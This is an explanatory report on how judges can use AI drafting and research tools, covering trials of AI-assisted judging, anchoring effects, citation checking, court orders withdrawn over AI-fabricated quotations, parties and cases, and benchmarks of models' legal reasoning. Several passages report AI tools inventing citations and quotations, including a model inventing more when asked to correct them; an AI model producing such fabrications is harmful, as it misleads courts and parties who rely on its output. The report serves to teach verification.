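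The researchers also collected roughly 4,000 judgments that the judges themselves submitted through the courses. A GPT model compared each judge's judgments from before and after the course on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It picked the later judgment as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the tool and its course, against 42% for judges without the tool. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 pairs without knowing which judgment came first. They agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

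That is decent evidence about how well the judgments read. But the lawyers compared two finished texts, so they couldn't notice an argument the judge had left out. They could also reward a clear account of the evidence without knowing whether a witness had really said what it reported. Another measure, the number of legal arguments, counted references to statutes and precedents, so a fabricated citation would have raised the score.

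The experiment did not measure verification either. The footnotes made the sources easy to open, but the results cover logins, prompts and tasks, not how often judges clicked. These data can't distinguish judges who checked every answer from judges who checked none if both groups closed similar numbers of cases and wrote equally clear prose. The best-supported finding is that a short course can change which tasks judges hand over.

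### The Minnesota trial

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors at the University of Minnesota, expected that judges would understand the law less well if they read an AI summary of it first. In autumn 2025 they ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students, and they published it in April 2026. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used it only for a final revision. The students' problem concerned an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that stay attached to movable goods when the goods change hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design, and University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* summarises most of the results.

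| Task | Time allowed | Who had AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | One group | The AI group's memos were 50% to 70% better, and the group finished faster |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | Nobody | The AI group did no worse |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem, with the first memo to hand | 60 minutes | Nobody | The AI group did better |
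| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | Weaker memos often improved; stronger ones sometimes got worse |

The third result was the opposite of what the professors had predicted. They found that the AI group's advantage disappeared once they allowed for the quality of each student's first memo. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz attributed the improvement to a stronger understanding of the legal framework. But students could consult their first memo during the third task, so the AI group may just have had better notes. The closed-book questions would separate the two explanations, but the reported finding on those is only that early AI use did no harm.

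Either way, the trial is evidence against the strict version of "think first", in which a judge should not use AI until they have worked out the law alone. But these students did more than read a summary. Schwarcz explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the professors had told them to read the sources, check the model's output against them and ask follow-up questions. Gemini's output also covered the rule but not who should win the client's case. The trial did not test what happens when a judge opens a finished draft and learns the proposed outcome along with the law.

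Students who had already done well tended to get lower marks after revising with AI. Schwarcz speculates that they were tired, had only 20 minutes and deferred too much to Gemini, which made subtle changes of wording that blurred their meaning. In a ruling, "The worker has not shown that the company knew" could become "the company did not know", which reads better but turns a failure of proof into a finding of fact. Some of the decline in marks may be a statistical artefact, however. Graders are never perfectly consistent, so memos with unusually high marks would tend to score a little lower at the second marking even if nobody had changed them. Since everybody revised with AI, there was no comparison group to show how much of the decline this explains.

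This complicates the Pakistani advice, which treated editing as low-risk. Editing carries little risk of fabricated citations, because the task rarely calls for adding any. But it can change the meaning, and that risk is greatest for a judge who chose the words carefully before handing them over.

### The pull of a first answer

Experiments with judges give good reason to worry about seeing an outcome too early. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave US federal magistrate judges a description of a serious injury and asked how much they would award. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless request to dismiss the case because it was supposedly worth less than $75,000, the court's minimum. Almost all of them rejected the request, yet this group awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had never seen the lower figure.

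Even an obviously meaningless number can have this effect. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, had legal experts set a prosecutor's sentencing demand by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded. In a shoplifting case, experts who threw a high number gave sentences of about eight months, and those who threw a low one gave about five. An analysis summarised in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* found that a defendant's counter-offer helps somewhat but does not substantially reduce the first number's effect, and that anchoring effects are somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones.

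These results apply most directly to AI drafts that propose a figure, such as damages, costs or a prison term. Applying them to a conclusion such as "the claim is too late" is an extrapolation. Unlike a die, a draft usually contains some real information, so a judge who moves towards it is not necessarily making a mistake. But the judge cannot easily tell afterwards how much of the movement came from the draft's reasons and how much from seeing the draft first.

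### Answering before the machine

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs with 199 people who had to find lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals. Some participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than showing them the suggestion with an explanation. People still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

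The benefit was less clear for professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first seems to have made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

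Writing down a tentative view first did not make the radiologists slower, which surprised the researchers. That finding may not carry over to courts, because a radiologist looks at the X-ray anyway, while a judge with a draft can skip the briefs. Suppose each side in the overtime case files a 20-page brief and the judge reads at two minutes a page. Reading both takes 80 minutes, and writing down a tentative view might take another ten. Most of that time is spent reading, which a judge needs to do anyway if the decision is to be their own.

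### What judges would keep

*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on three focus groups from 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them justices of the UK Supreme Court. The judges wanted to keep making the final evaluation of a case themselves, and one described it as practical reasoning, not pure logic. They also thought people facing prison or the loss of their children would expect a human to decide, even if a machine might do it better.

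The judges' other boundaries depended on the court. Appeal judges found it tedious to set out facts that a lower court had already established, and were happy to have help. In a trial court, the parties often disagree about the facts. The one county court judge in the study called finding them "the main part of our job" and was firm that a human should do it. On this view, the trial judge in the overtime case would do better not to have AI summarize the payroll manager's deposition, although the same summary might be harmless on appeal.

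The judges were more willing to hand over routine extensions of time, versions of judgments for children or the public, and perhaps some small claims, such as a £500 dispute over a used car. They disagreed about some of the tasks in between. One wanted AI to write the three-quarters of a judgment that recounts the facts, the law and the arguments, leaving the judge to add the decision. Another worried that judges who stopped browsing the papers would miss the document that does not fit. A third wanted a short summary and a suggested answer, and thought this would save 10% of their time.

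The last suggestion carries the risk shown in the anchoring experiments. The concern about browsing is also persuasive, because an account of the arguments can leave something out, and a judge who has written only the final paragraph is badly placed to notice. But 11 of the 12 judges are from the High Court or above, so they don't represent the courts with the heaviest caseloads. Several of the senior judges write every word themselves and enjoy it, while a county court judge with a long list may see the trade-off differently.

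One participating judge raised a problem with thinking first. Judges who search through documents already half-believe they know the answer, the judge said, so they risk finding only what confirms it, whereas "The AI doesn't know what you think the answer is." That is true only if the prompt doesn't reveal the judge's view. Judge Rodriguez's prompt revealed it by asking the model to show how the Texas law had limited speech.

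### One motion, step by step

Suppose that the judge in the overtime case must rule on the company's request to throw the claim out as too late. The judge has a research tool, a drafting tool and both sides' papers. A sensible order would be:

1. **Read both briefs before any AI text.** The judge leaves the company's proposed order until later, since it is also a draft with an answer in it, whoever or whatever wrote it.
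2. **Ask a neutral question about the law.** The judge asks which deadlines apply to unpaid wages, when each one starts and what exceptions exist, and then opens the statute and the main cases. This is close to what the Minnesota students did successfully.
3. **Use the tool to find evidence, not to weigh it.** The judge asks for every passage in the deposition about what the company knew, whichever side it helps, and reads those pages. The briefs offer a way to spot passages that the tool missed.
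4. **Write a tentative view in a few lines.** For example: "Probably let the claim continue. The manager admits knowing about unpaid hours (p. 41), so three years may apply. Best point against: the admission may concern another warehouse. If so, I would change my mind about the older wages."
5. **Get the draft without showing the tool that note.** Where the draft and the note differ, in the result or the reasons, the judge goes back to the statute or transcript instead of splitting the difference.
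6. **Edit last, and not when tired.** If the judge uses AI to polish the text, the changes should be visible, and the judge should reread every sentence that states a finding or a legal test.

The judge could instead give the note to the tool at step 5 and ask for a ruling that reaches that result. This is quicker, and the outcome is clearly the judge's. But the tool will then make the best case for a first impression, and the judge won't find out whether a draft written without the note would have come out differently.

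The written view in step 4 is harder to revise unconsciously after reading a persuasive draft than a view the judge only holds in mind. Writing it also forces the judge to name a fact that would change the result, and leaves a record of what the draft changed. But a first impression can be wrong, and writing it down may make it harder to give up. The radiologists resisted good advice, and judges might too. For twelve motions in an evening, the notes would also take two hours on top of the reading.

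None of these experiments tested judges who wrote down a view before reading an AI draft, so the case for doing so rests on inference. Writing down a view first seems worth ten minutes when the parties dispute the facts, when the law calls for an evaluation, or when the draft will propose a number. It is a waste of time for an extension that nobody opposes. If the judge lacks time for both reading the filings and writing the note, the reading matters more, because a tentative view based only on the company's brief would anchor the judge even before the draft could.

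## Checking citations, quotations and facts against their sources

A judge who has read both briefs will notice some mistakes in an AI draft straight away, but probably not an invented quotation, because nobody remembers forty decisions word for word. Somebody in chambers has to open the sources and compare them with the draft line by line.

### Five questions for every line

The person checking first marks every authority, every quotation and every statement about what happened or what a witness said, then asks whichever of five questions apply to each. The table shows one way a small chambers could divide the work.

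| Question | Who answers it | What software can settle alone | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | An intern or clerk | Whether a legal database holds a decision with that name, court, year and number | Looking elsewhere for very recent or unpublished decisions before calling one fabricated |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | An intern or clerk | Whether the exact words are there | Checking any cuts, and whether the words come from the court, a dissenting judge or a lawyer whose argument the court was repeating |
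| Does it support the statement? | A law clerk who did not prepare the draft; the judge, for authorities that decide the case | Very little, though it can find the likeliest passage | Reading the cited page and enough around it to see what the court decided |
| Is it still good law? | A law clerk | Whether later decisions or amendments mention it | Reading those and deciding whether they affect this point |
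| Does the factual statement match the record? | A law clerk; the judge, for disputed facts | Whether names match the court file and quoted words appear in a transcript | Reading the whole answer or exhibit |

Suppose the overtime draft calls the deadline for late claims "strict and without exception", citing *Orrin v. Castell Stores*, and reports that the payroll manager "had no knowledge of unpaid hours". In this invented state, *Orrin* is a real decision, and a clerk can quickly find it in a database and find the quotation with a word search. But *Orrin* was about an unpaid invoice, and a clerk who reads the page will see that the court was discussing contracts. The words about the manager are also in the transcript, on page 41, but the worker's lawyer said them. The lawyer asked, "Are you telling us you had no knowledge of unpaid hours?" and the manager replied, "I knew by March."

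To answer the fourth question, a clerk needs a citator, a service that lists later decisions mentioning a case and flags those that criticise or overrule it. A flag may concern a different part of the case from the one cited, so the clerk still has to read the later decision. For a statute, the clerk needs the version in force at the relevant time, which in the overtime case means on each payday.

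Claims that something is absent take longer to check. If the draft states that nothing in the record suggests the company knew, the clerk has to search the whole transcript and the exhibits, and look up every passage the worker's brief cites on the point.

Someone other than the draft's author should answer the third and fifth questions, because the author already believes that the passages support the draft. But the judge cannot leave all the checking to clerks if the decision is to be the judge's own. A motion usually depends on a few authorities and a few pages of evidence, which the judge can read personally.

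### How often research tools get it wrong

The best-known study of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), tested products that are now old. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, put about 200 legal questions to commercial tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, in 43%.

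A judge who asked only the first two questions in the table would have missed many of these errors. In one answer, Lexis+ AI set out the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case is real and contains the test, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

These percentages are a poor guide to the tools a court can buy in late 2026, because vendors have replaced the underlying models since 2024. The researchers also deliberately included false premises in some questions, so the error rate in ordinary use may have been lower even then. The figures apply to whole answers, while a clerk needs to know how often a single citation is wrong. A court choosing a tool should ask the vendor for a recent test that reports nonexistent authorities and unsupported statements separately, because software can easily catch the first kind of error, but a person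 has to read the cited source to catch the second.

Even a low error rate matters in a long draft. If 1% of a tool's citations were wrong, independently of one another, a draft with 40 citations would have a 33% chance of containing at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.99^40). At 0.1%, the chance would still be about 4%.

A language model can also help with the checking. A current model may well notice a misdescribed authority that a tired clerk would miss, and following up its warning takes only the time to open the page. Its approval is less useful, particularly if it wrote the draft. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces a court's account of a lawyer named Wilkins who had a human law clerk review a brief drafted by Claude. The clerk found invented quotations. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them, and it invented more. The clerk's check had worked, but Wilkins filed the second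 version without any review and faced a sanction.

Commercial cite-checking programs now contain AI too. The two judges whose withdrawn orders are described below both mentioned this in their explanations and said that their clerks verify the program's work. If the clerks had to repeat all of that work, the program would save no time. A more efficient rule is to rely on the program for database lookups, follow up its warnings, and have a person read each cited source to check that it supports the claim, even when the program gives no warning.

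### Two rulings that skipped the check

In October 2025, two US federal judges explained in writing how false statements had got into rulings issued in their names. Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to ask them.

In the New Jersey case, investors sued CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. On 30 June 2025, a ruling by Judge Julien Neals attributed two statements to the defendants, including that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". On 22 July, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court that the sources cited for those statements did not contain them (Grassley, 2025). The ruling also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss certain cases that they had in fact dismissed. Neals withdrew the ruling on 23 July. A new ruling on 19 August also allowed the investors'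 suit to continue.

Neals (2025) attributed the errors to a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anybody. The judge had banned this in chambers, but only verbally. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this early draft was mistakenly docketed, or placed on the court's official file, before that review. Neals has since put the ban in writing and strengthened the review process.

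A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but it might not have stopped this intern, whose law school also had a strict policy against using generative AI in internships. A ban on staff use also can't prevent false citations in the parties' own briefs. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain from embracing the technology. Either way, the review is more useful than a ban because it can catch a false quotation from any source.

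The Mississippi order contained more errors, and stranger ones. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency ban, against a state law known as House Bill 1193. The law restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists what an appeal court later found wrong with the order:

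- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them.
- It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it.
- It stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law.
- It relied on declarations, or sworn written statements, by four people who appear nowhere in the record.
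- It cited a case that does not exist.

One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the court file. Wingate (2025) said the clerk used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" and blamed "a lapse in human oversight". As in New Jersey, an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. Magnolia Tribune reported that both sides noticed the errors, including the plaintiffs, who had won. The state consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction two days after the order.

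Almost none of these errors required legal judgement to find. Anyone could have compared the parties' names with the complaint in about five minutes. Searching for the four phrases, four declarations, three cancelled programmes and one case would have taken another 24 minutes, at two minutes each. But a reviewer would not have known in advance which lines were false, so they would have had to check them all.

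Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches the judge, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing is a good safeguard because nobody can print a case that does not exist, the reviewer has the text at hand, and anyone can see that a draft without its printouts is unfinished. But the printing rule covers only cases, so it would have exposed only one item on the list above. Catching the false parties, declarations and statutory phrases depends entirely on what the second clerk checks. A chambers could extend the rule by also attaching the cited pages of the record and the text of the statute.

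Neither judge said who had released the draft, or whether the judge had read it first. Both were also describing their own chambers, and a filing mistake is less embarrassing than a failed review. If their accounts are right, outsiders can learn nothing from the two episodes about how well either chambers' review works, because neither draft went through it.

The correspondence also contains mistakes. Wingate's letter twice gives the year in the Mississippi case number as 21 instead of 25. A footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals mistakenly names Wingate as the judge in the New Jersey case. Grassley also wrote that the August ruling did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed to a footnote on its tenth page that did. People made mistakes like these long before chatbots, and comparing the letters with the court files would have caught all of them.

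In both cases, the parties' lawyers did the checking that chambers had skipped. The false quotations in the New Jersey case stood for more than three weeks before anybody wrote to the court. In a speech in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley pointed out that the parties were sophisticated and had the money and legal talent to push back. He feared that the truth might never have come out if the same thing had happened to a poor person or someone without a lawyer.

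### The corrected order still cited a nonexistent case

Wingate replaced the Mississippi order on 23 July. The new version bore the original's date stamp of 20 July, although its signature was dated 22 July, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He took the original off the public docket. When the state asked him to restore it, he refused and called the mistakes clerical. According to the later letter, "clerical" meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result.

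That description is hard to accept for some of the errors. A court that blocks a law before trial needs evidence that the law will otherwise cause serious harm. The errors included three cancelled programmes and four sworn statements that did not exist, and that would have been evidence of this kind if real.

The correction dealt with the errors that the state had reported, but it left in *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeal court for the Fourth Circuit. A database lookup would have shown in about a minute that there is no such case. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation before the end of July 2025, as Robinson notes. It was still in the corrected order when three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Mississippi, heard the state's appeal on 31 August 2026.

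By then Wingate had issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case ends. The state was appealing the injunction and also wanted a new judge. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, agreed that the AI errors were serious, but added, "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

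McDuff may well have been right about the outcome. Wingate also knew the case from the lawyers, and might have blocked the law based on accurate facts. But nobody outside chambers can establish that from an order that mixes true and invented support. The judge's question, whether the decision depended on the real facts, is a practical form of the tracking condition.

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, No. 25-60496 (22 October 2026), the Fifth Circuit set aside the preliminary injunction, sent the case back to the trial court, and told that court's chief judge to assign the rest of it to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors" and called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The Fifth Circuit regards reassignment as an extraordinary power and has two tests for using it, and the panel found that both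 were met (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

The panel did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional, but it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law and which legal rules to apply. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the last paragraph of the opinion, which set aside the injunction, returned the case and ordered the reassignment. All three judges therefore supported a new judge, but only two endorsed the harsh language. In a three-sentence concurrence, Haynes added that the trial court should make sure teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as Title VII, a federal civil rights law, provides.

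The fabrications clearly contributed to the change of judge, but they don't fully explain why the plaintiffs lost their injunction. The majority also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, and the invented parties and declarations were in the earlier restraining order. The court imposed no sanction on Wingate, though eight months earlier it had ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief written largely or wholly by AI that the lawyer had not verified (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief*, 2026). Much of the harm fell on the plaintiffs, who had not written the false lines and had helped to get them corrected. Mississippi can now enforce the law against them while a new judge learns the case.

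Wilkins and Wingate both corrected a text without rechecking it from the beginning. A report of one fabricated line is evidence about every other line from the same source, though the natural response is to repair only the line reported. The people who report it have no duty to find every error; the state's lawyers were looking for mistakes that affected their clients. A chambers that learns of one fabrication should therefore treat the whole draft as unchecked and start again at the first citation.

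### Six and a half hours

A full check of a long ruling takes most of a working day. The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Item | Full check | Shortened check |
|---|---|---|
| 40 authorities | 6 minutes each: 4 hours | 20 at 6 minutes, 20 looked up at 1 minute: 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 15 quotations | 2 minutes each: 30 minutes | The same: 30 minutes |
| 60 references to the record | 2 minutes each: 2 hours | 25 at 2 minutes, plus 5 minutes for names: 55 minutes |
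| Total | 6 hours 30 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |

At two minutes a page, six minutes is only enough to read the cited page and one on either side. Reading those pages will usually show that a decision is about contracts and not wages, but it may not show that the court changed its mind ten pages later.

Whether the AI draft still saves time after the full check depends on how long the ruling would have taken without it. Suppose a clerk needs twelve hours to write the ruling from the sources, or two hours with the tool. The full check adds six and a half hours, so using the tool takes eight and a half hours in total and saves three and a half. If the clerk could have written the ruling in eight hours without the tool, using it would take half an hour longer.

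That comparison assumes that the check is entirely extra work, which is often wrong. Neals and Wingate both described several levels of review as standard practice for every draft, whoever wrote it. A chambers that actually does this already spends the six and a half hours on checking, so it keeps all the time the tool saves. But a clerk who writes from the sources has read them by the time the draft is finished, and can often confirm a citation from memory or notes. With an AI draft, the check may be the first time anyone in chambers opens the cited decision, so cutting it short is riskier than with a clerk's own draft.

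Fully checking fifty rulings of this size takes 325 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's full-time work. Few chambers have that much time, so they will skip something. It is better to choose what to skip before starting than to stop when time runs out.

The shortened check in the table still covers the quotations, because they are quick to check and a false one is hard to excuse. It also includes looking up every authority and running it through a citator, which takes about a minute each. It saves time by leaving 20 of the 40 authorities unread. These should be the ones cited for points that both sides accept and that chambers has dealt with many times, such as the general test for dismissing a claim. Authorities on a disputed or unfamiliar point should still be read. A clerk has no earlier knowledge to rely on when a legal question is novel, and the federal courts' interim guidance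 recommends extreme caution when AI helps with such questions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025).

The clerk also saves time on the record by checking only the 25 statements that the parties dispute or that affect the result, including the one about page 41. The clerk skips the 35 references to background, such as when the company opened its second warehouse. The five minutes for names are included because the Mississippi order got 13 of the parties wrong, even though the parties' identities seem like background that no model could get wrong.

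The shortened check saves two hours and 45 minutes but leaves 55 items that nobody has read in the source. If one in a hundred is wrong, about half of all rulings will contain a mistake among those items. Most such mistakes would not change who wins, but they could embarrass the court, and a later judge may copy a misstated test into another ruling. The larger danger is wrongly treating a reference as background. If the company's proposed order treats the manager's knowledge as undisputed and the draft follows it, a clerk who sorts the references by reading only the draft will put page 41 among those to skip. The clerk therefore has to start the sorting from the two briefs.

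Chambers can also shorten the check by shortening the draft. A model can easily add a fourth citation for an agreed point, which then takes a person six minutes to check. Removing ten unnecessary authorities before the check begins saves an hour and removes the risk that any of them is false. The ruling isn't ready to sign if a statement needs an authority and nobody has time to read one.

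## Checking the argument itself

A clerk can read every cited page of all forty authorities in a draft, find no errors, and still hand the judge a ruling for the wrong side, because a draft can omit something important or draw a faulty inference without misstating any source.

### A wrong ruling without a false citation

A former forklift driver sues the storage company from the overtime case, under the same invented wage law. The driver claims $400 of unpaid overtime for each of 28 monthly paydays, from 31 January 2022 to 30 April 2024, and files the suit on 1 June 2026. The company replies that the limitation period, the legal deadline for suing, has run out. After a one-day trial without a jury, the judge receives an AI draft that dismisses the claim. Its argument comes down to four lines:

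- Issue: did the driver sue in time?
- Rule: a worker has two years from each payday (section 12(1) of the wage statute; *Tarn v. Millgate Foods*), and not knowing the law does not extend the deadline (*Ostrow v. Pell Freight*).
- Facts: the last payday was 30 April 2024, and the driver sued on 1 June 2026.
- Inference: the deadline for the last payday passed on 30 April 2026, and the others passed earlier, so the whole claim is too late.

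In this invented state, both decisions are real, the draft quotes them exactly, and no later court has overruled either. The dates match the payslips. But section 12(2), which the draft omits, gives a worker three years if the employer knew on that payday that it was underpaying. In Exhibit 14, an email of 12 September 2023, the payroll manager told head office that drivers were working an unpaid hour after clocking out. So the company knew from the payday of 30 September 2023 onwards. That leaves eight paydays within the time limit, and the driver should win $3,200.

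Reading *Tarn* in full would not have helped. The worker in that case never alleged that the employer knew, so the court had no reason to discuss section 12(2). A current model given the full statute would probably mention the exception. It is more likely to omit it if a clerk pastes in the company's proposed order and asks for a ruling on those grounds.

Two litigators describe filings of this kind in Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026). One brief cited genuine cases, but its arguments depended on unproven facts unconnected to the record. Another opponent cited the authorities from the litigators' own earlier brief for the opposite conclusion. The litigators are complaining about the other side and offer no proof that AI wrote the filings, but a citation check would miss problems like these.

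### Taking the draft apart

The judge can start by writing the draft's issue, rule, facts and inference in one line each, as above. If nobody can do this for a nine-page draft, the judge already has a reason not to sign it. The issue should match the dispute in the two briefs. To check the rule, the judge reads the whole section of the statute, including the subsections after the one the draft quotes. To check the facts, the judge asks what else the rule makes relevant. Here, section 12(2) makes the company's knowledge relevant, and the draft contains nothing about it. To test the inference, the judge can change one fact and see whether the result would have to change too. Removing the email in Exhibit 14 from the case would leave this draft unchanged, although the email is worth $3,200 to the driver.

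Next, the judge lists the best points of whichever side the draft rules against, using that side's brief rather than the draft's account of it. The driver's best points are the three-year deadline, the September email, and a May 2023 conversation in which the driver told a shift supervisor about the unpaid hour. The judge then looks for each point in the draft. The draft may leave a point out, or it may call the point "unpersuasive" without giving a reason, which is little better. Someone without a lawyer may not have raised their best point, so the judge still needs to read the statute.

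The judge or a clerk then asks the tool for a ruling that reaches the opposite result. They should do this in a new session with the same documents but without the first draft, so that the model does not simply respond to the first draft's points. The second draft is meant to reveal anything the first left out, and the judge has to check it against the record as carefully as the first.

| Point | First draft | Opposite draft | Statute and record |
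|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Two years | Three years | Three years if the company knew, otherwise two |
| When the company knew | Not mentioned | May 2023, from the shift supervisor | 12 September 2023, from the email; section 12(3) counts only people who approve pay, and the supervisor did not |
| Paydays in time | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Award | $0 | $4,400 | $3,200 |

Both drafts are wrong, and so is the midpoint of $2,200. The opposite draft was still useful because it led the judge to section 12(2). But the company is now partly losing, so the judge also has to look for its best points, such as that the email was about temporary staff, not this driver.

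Models can argue either side of a legal issue on demand. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LegalScope*, took 138 legal issues from 56 Chinese judgments and had models support the court's treatment of each issue, then oppose it. An automatic grader gave the 28 models an average score of 73 out of 100. They scored highest on keeping to the assigned side and the given facts (79) and lowest on choosing relevant authorities (67), so new authorities in an opposite draft need the same check as those in the first. A well-argued draft is also weak evidence that its side should win, since the same tool might have argued the other side about as well.

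For a nine-page draft, the method might take about an hour if the judge has already read the briefs: 15 minutes to reduce the draft to four lines, 10 to list the losing side's points and look for them, 18 to read the opposite draft, and 20 to settle the differences. The check is well worth an hour when the ruling ends somebody's claim.

### How well models reason about law

Whether that hour is worthwhile also depends on how often models get the argument wrong. Early evidence compared models with judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal by a military commander whom a war crimes tribunal had convicted of aiding atrocities. The experimenters varied whether an earlier decision favoured upholding the conviction and whether the commander seemed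 remorseful or contemptuous. The commander's attitude was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o followed the earlier decision and ignored the commander's character, as law students had done in another version of the experiment. The judges did roughly the reverse. When the commander was sympathetic but the earlier decision favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did. The 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, so only about eight judges considered each version. The earlier decision was only persuasive, so the judges were free not to follow it. GPT-4o worked from its own summary of the trial judgment because the full text, at about 164,000 words, was too long for it to process.

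The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute. It repeated with GPT-5 an experiment previously run on 61 federal judges. A passenger suffers $750,000 worth of pain and disfigurement in a car accident. Kansas law would cap damages for these at $250,000, and Nebraska law would not. The judge must decide which state's law applies. In half of the versions, the case is in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, did so 52% of the time.

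Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. It followed the South Dakota standard every time and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the shared home state.

Posner and Saran themselves doubt that every departure was an error, since the South Dakota standard lets a court weigh several connections. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. The judges also avoided the cap more often than the law seemed to allow, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured person. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5 judges twice as well as a judge. All participants also received both sides' arguments and the full text of every cited source, so the experiment tested whether they could apply law that was in front of them. It provides little evidence about whether a model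 would notice a missing exception.

Writing a whole judgment is harder. In 2025, Poland's public procurement office wanted to know whether models could help its National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over government contracts. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave three models the chamber's qualifying exam under its normal time limits. Unlike human candidates, the models could search statutes and past rulings. The official examiners marked the written judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. All three got zero for their use of legal provisions.

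GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case" and filled the reasoning with unrelated rulings. Yet it and Claude each earned 7 of the 10 points for language, and the examiners admitted that the texts had at first impressed them too. One said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". In a separate test, GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and other formal details with about 98% accuracy. A draft can therefore get every date in a limitation argument right and still apply the wrong rule. These were single attempts by models that developers have long since replaced, and GPT-4.1 is also one of the two weakest models in the Kansas and Nebraska experiment.

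The best late-2026 models are far stronger, and their remaining mistakes are now in the argument rather than the citations. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from real Thai decisions. As of 13 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 7.78 out of 10 on a scale based on the Thai bar exam. Answering from memory, it cited 6,157 statutory provisions and invented none. Even when given the provisions the court had relied on, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in only 72% to 92% of their answers. The match between an answer's citations and the court's accounted for just 13% of the differences in score.

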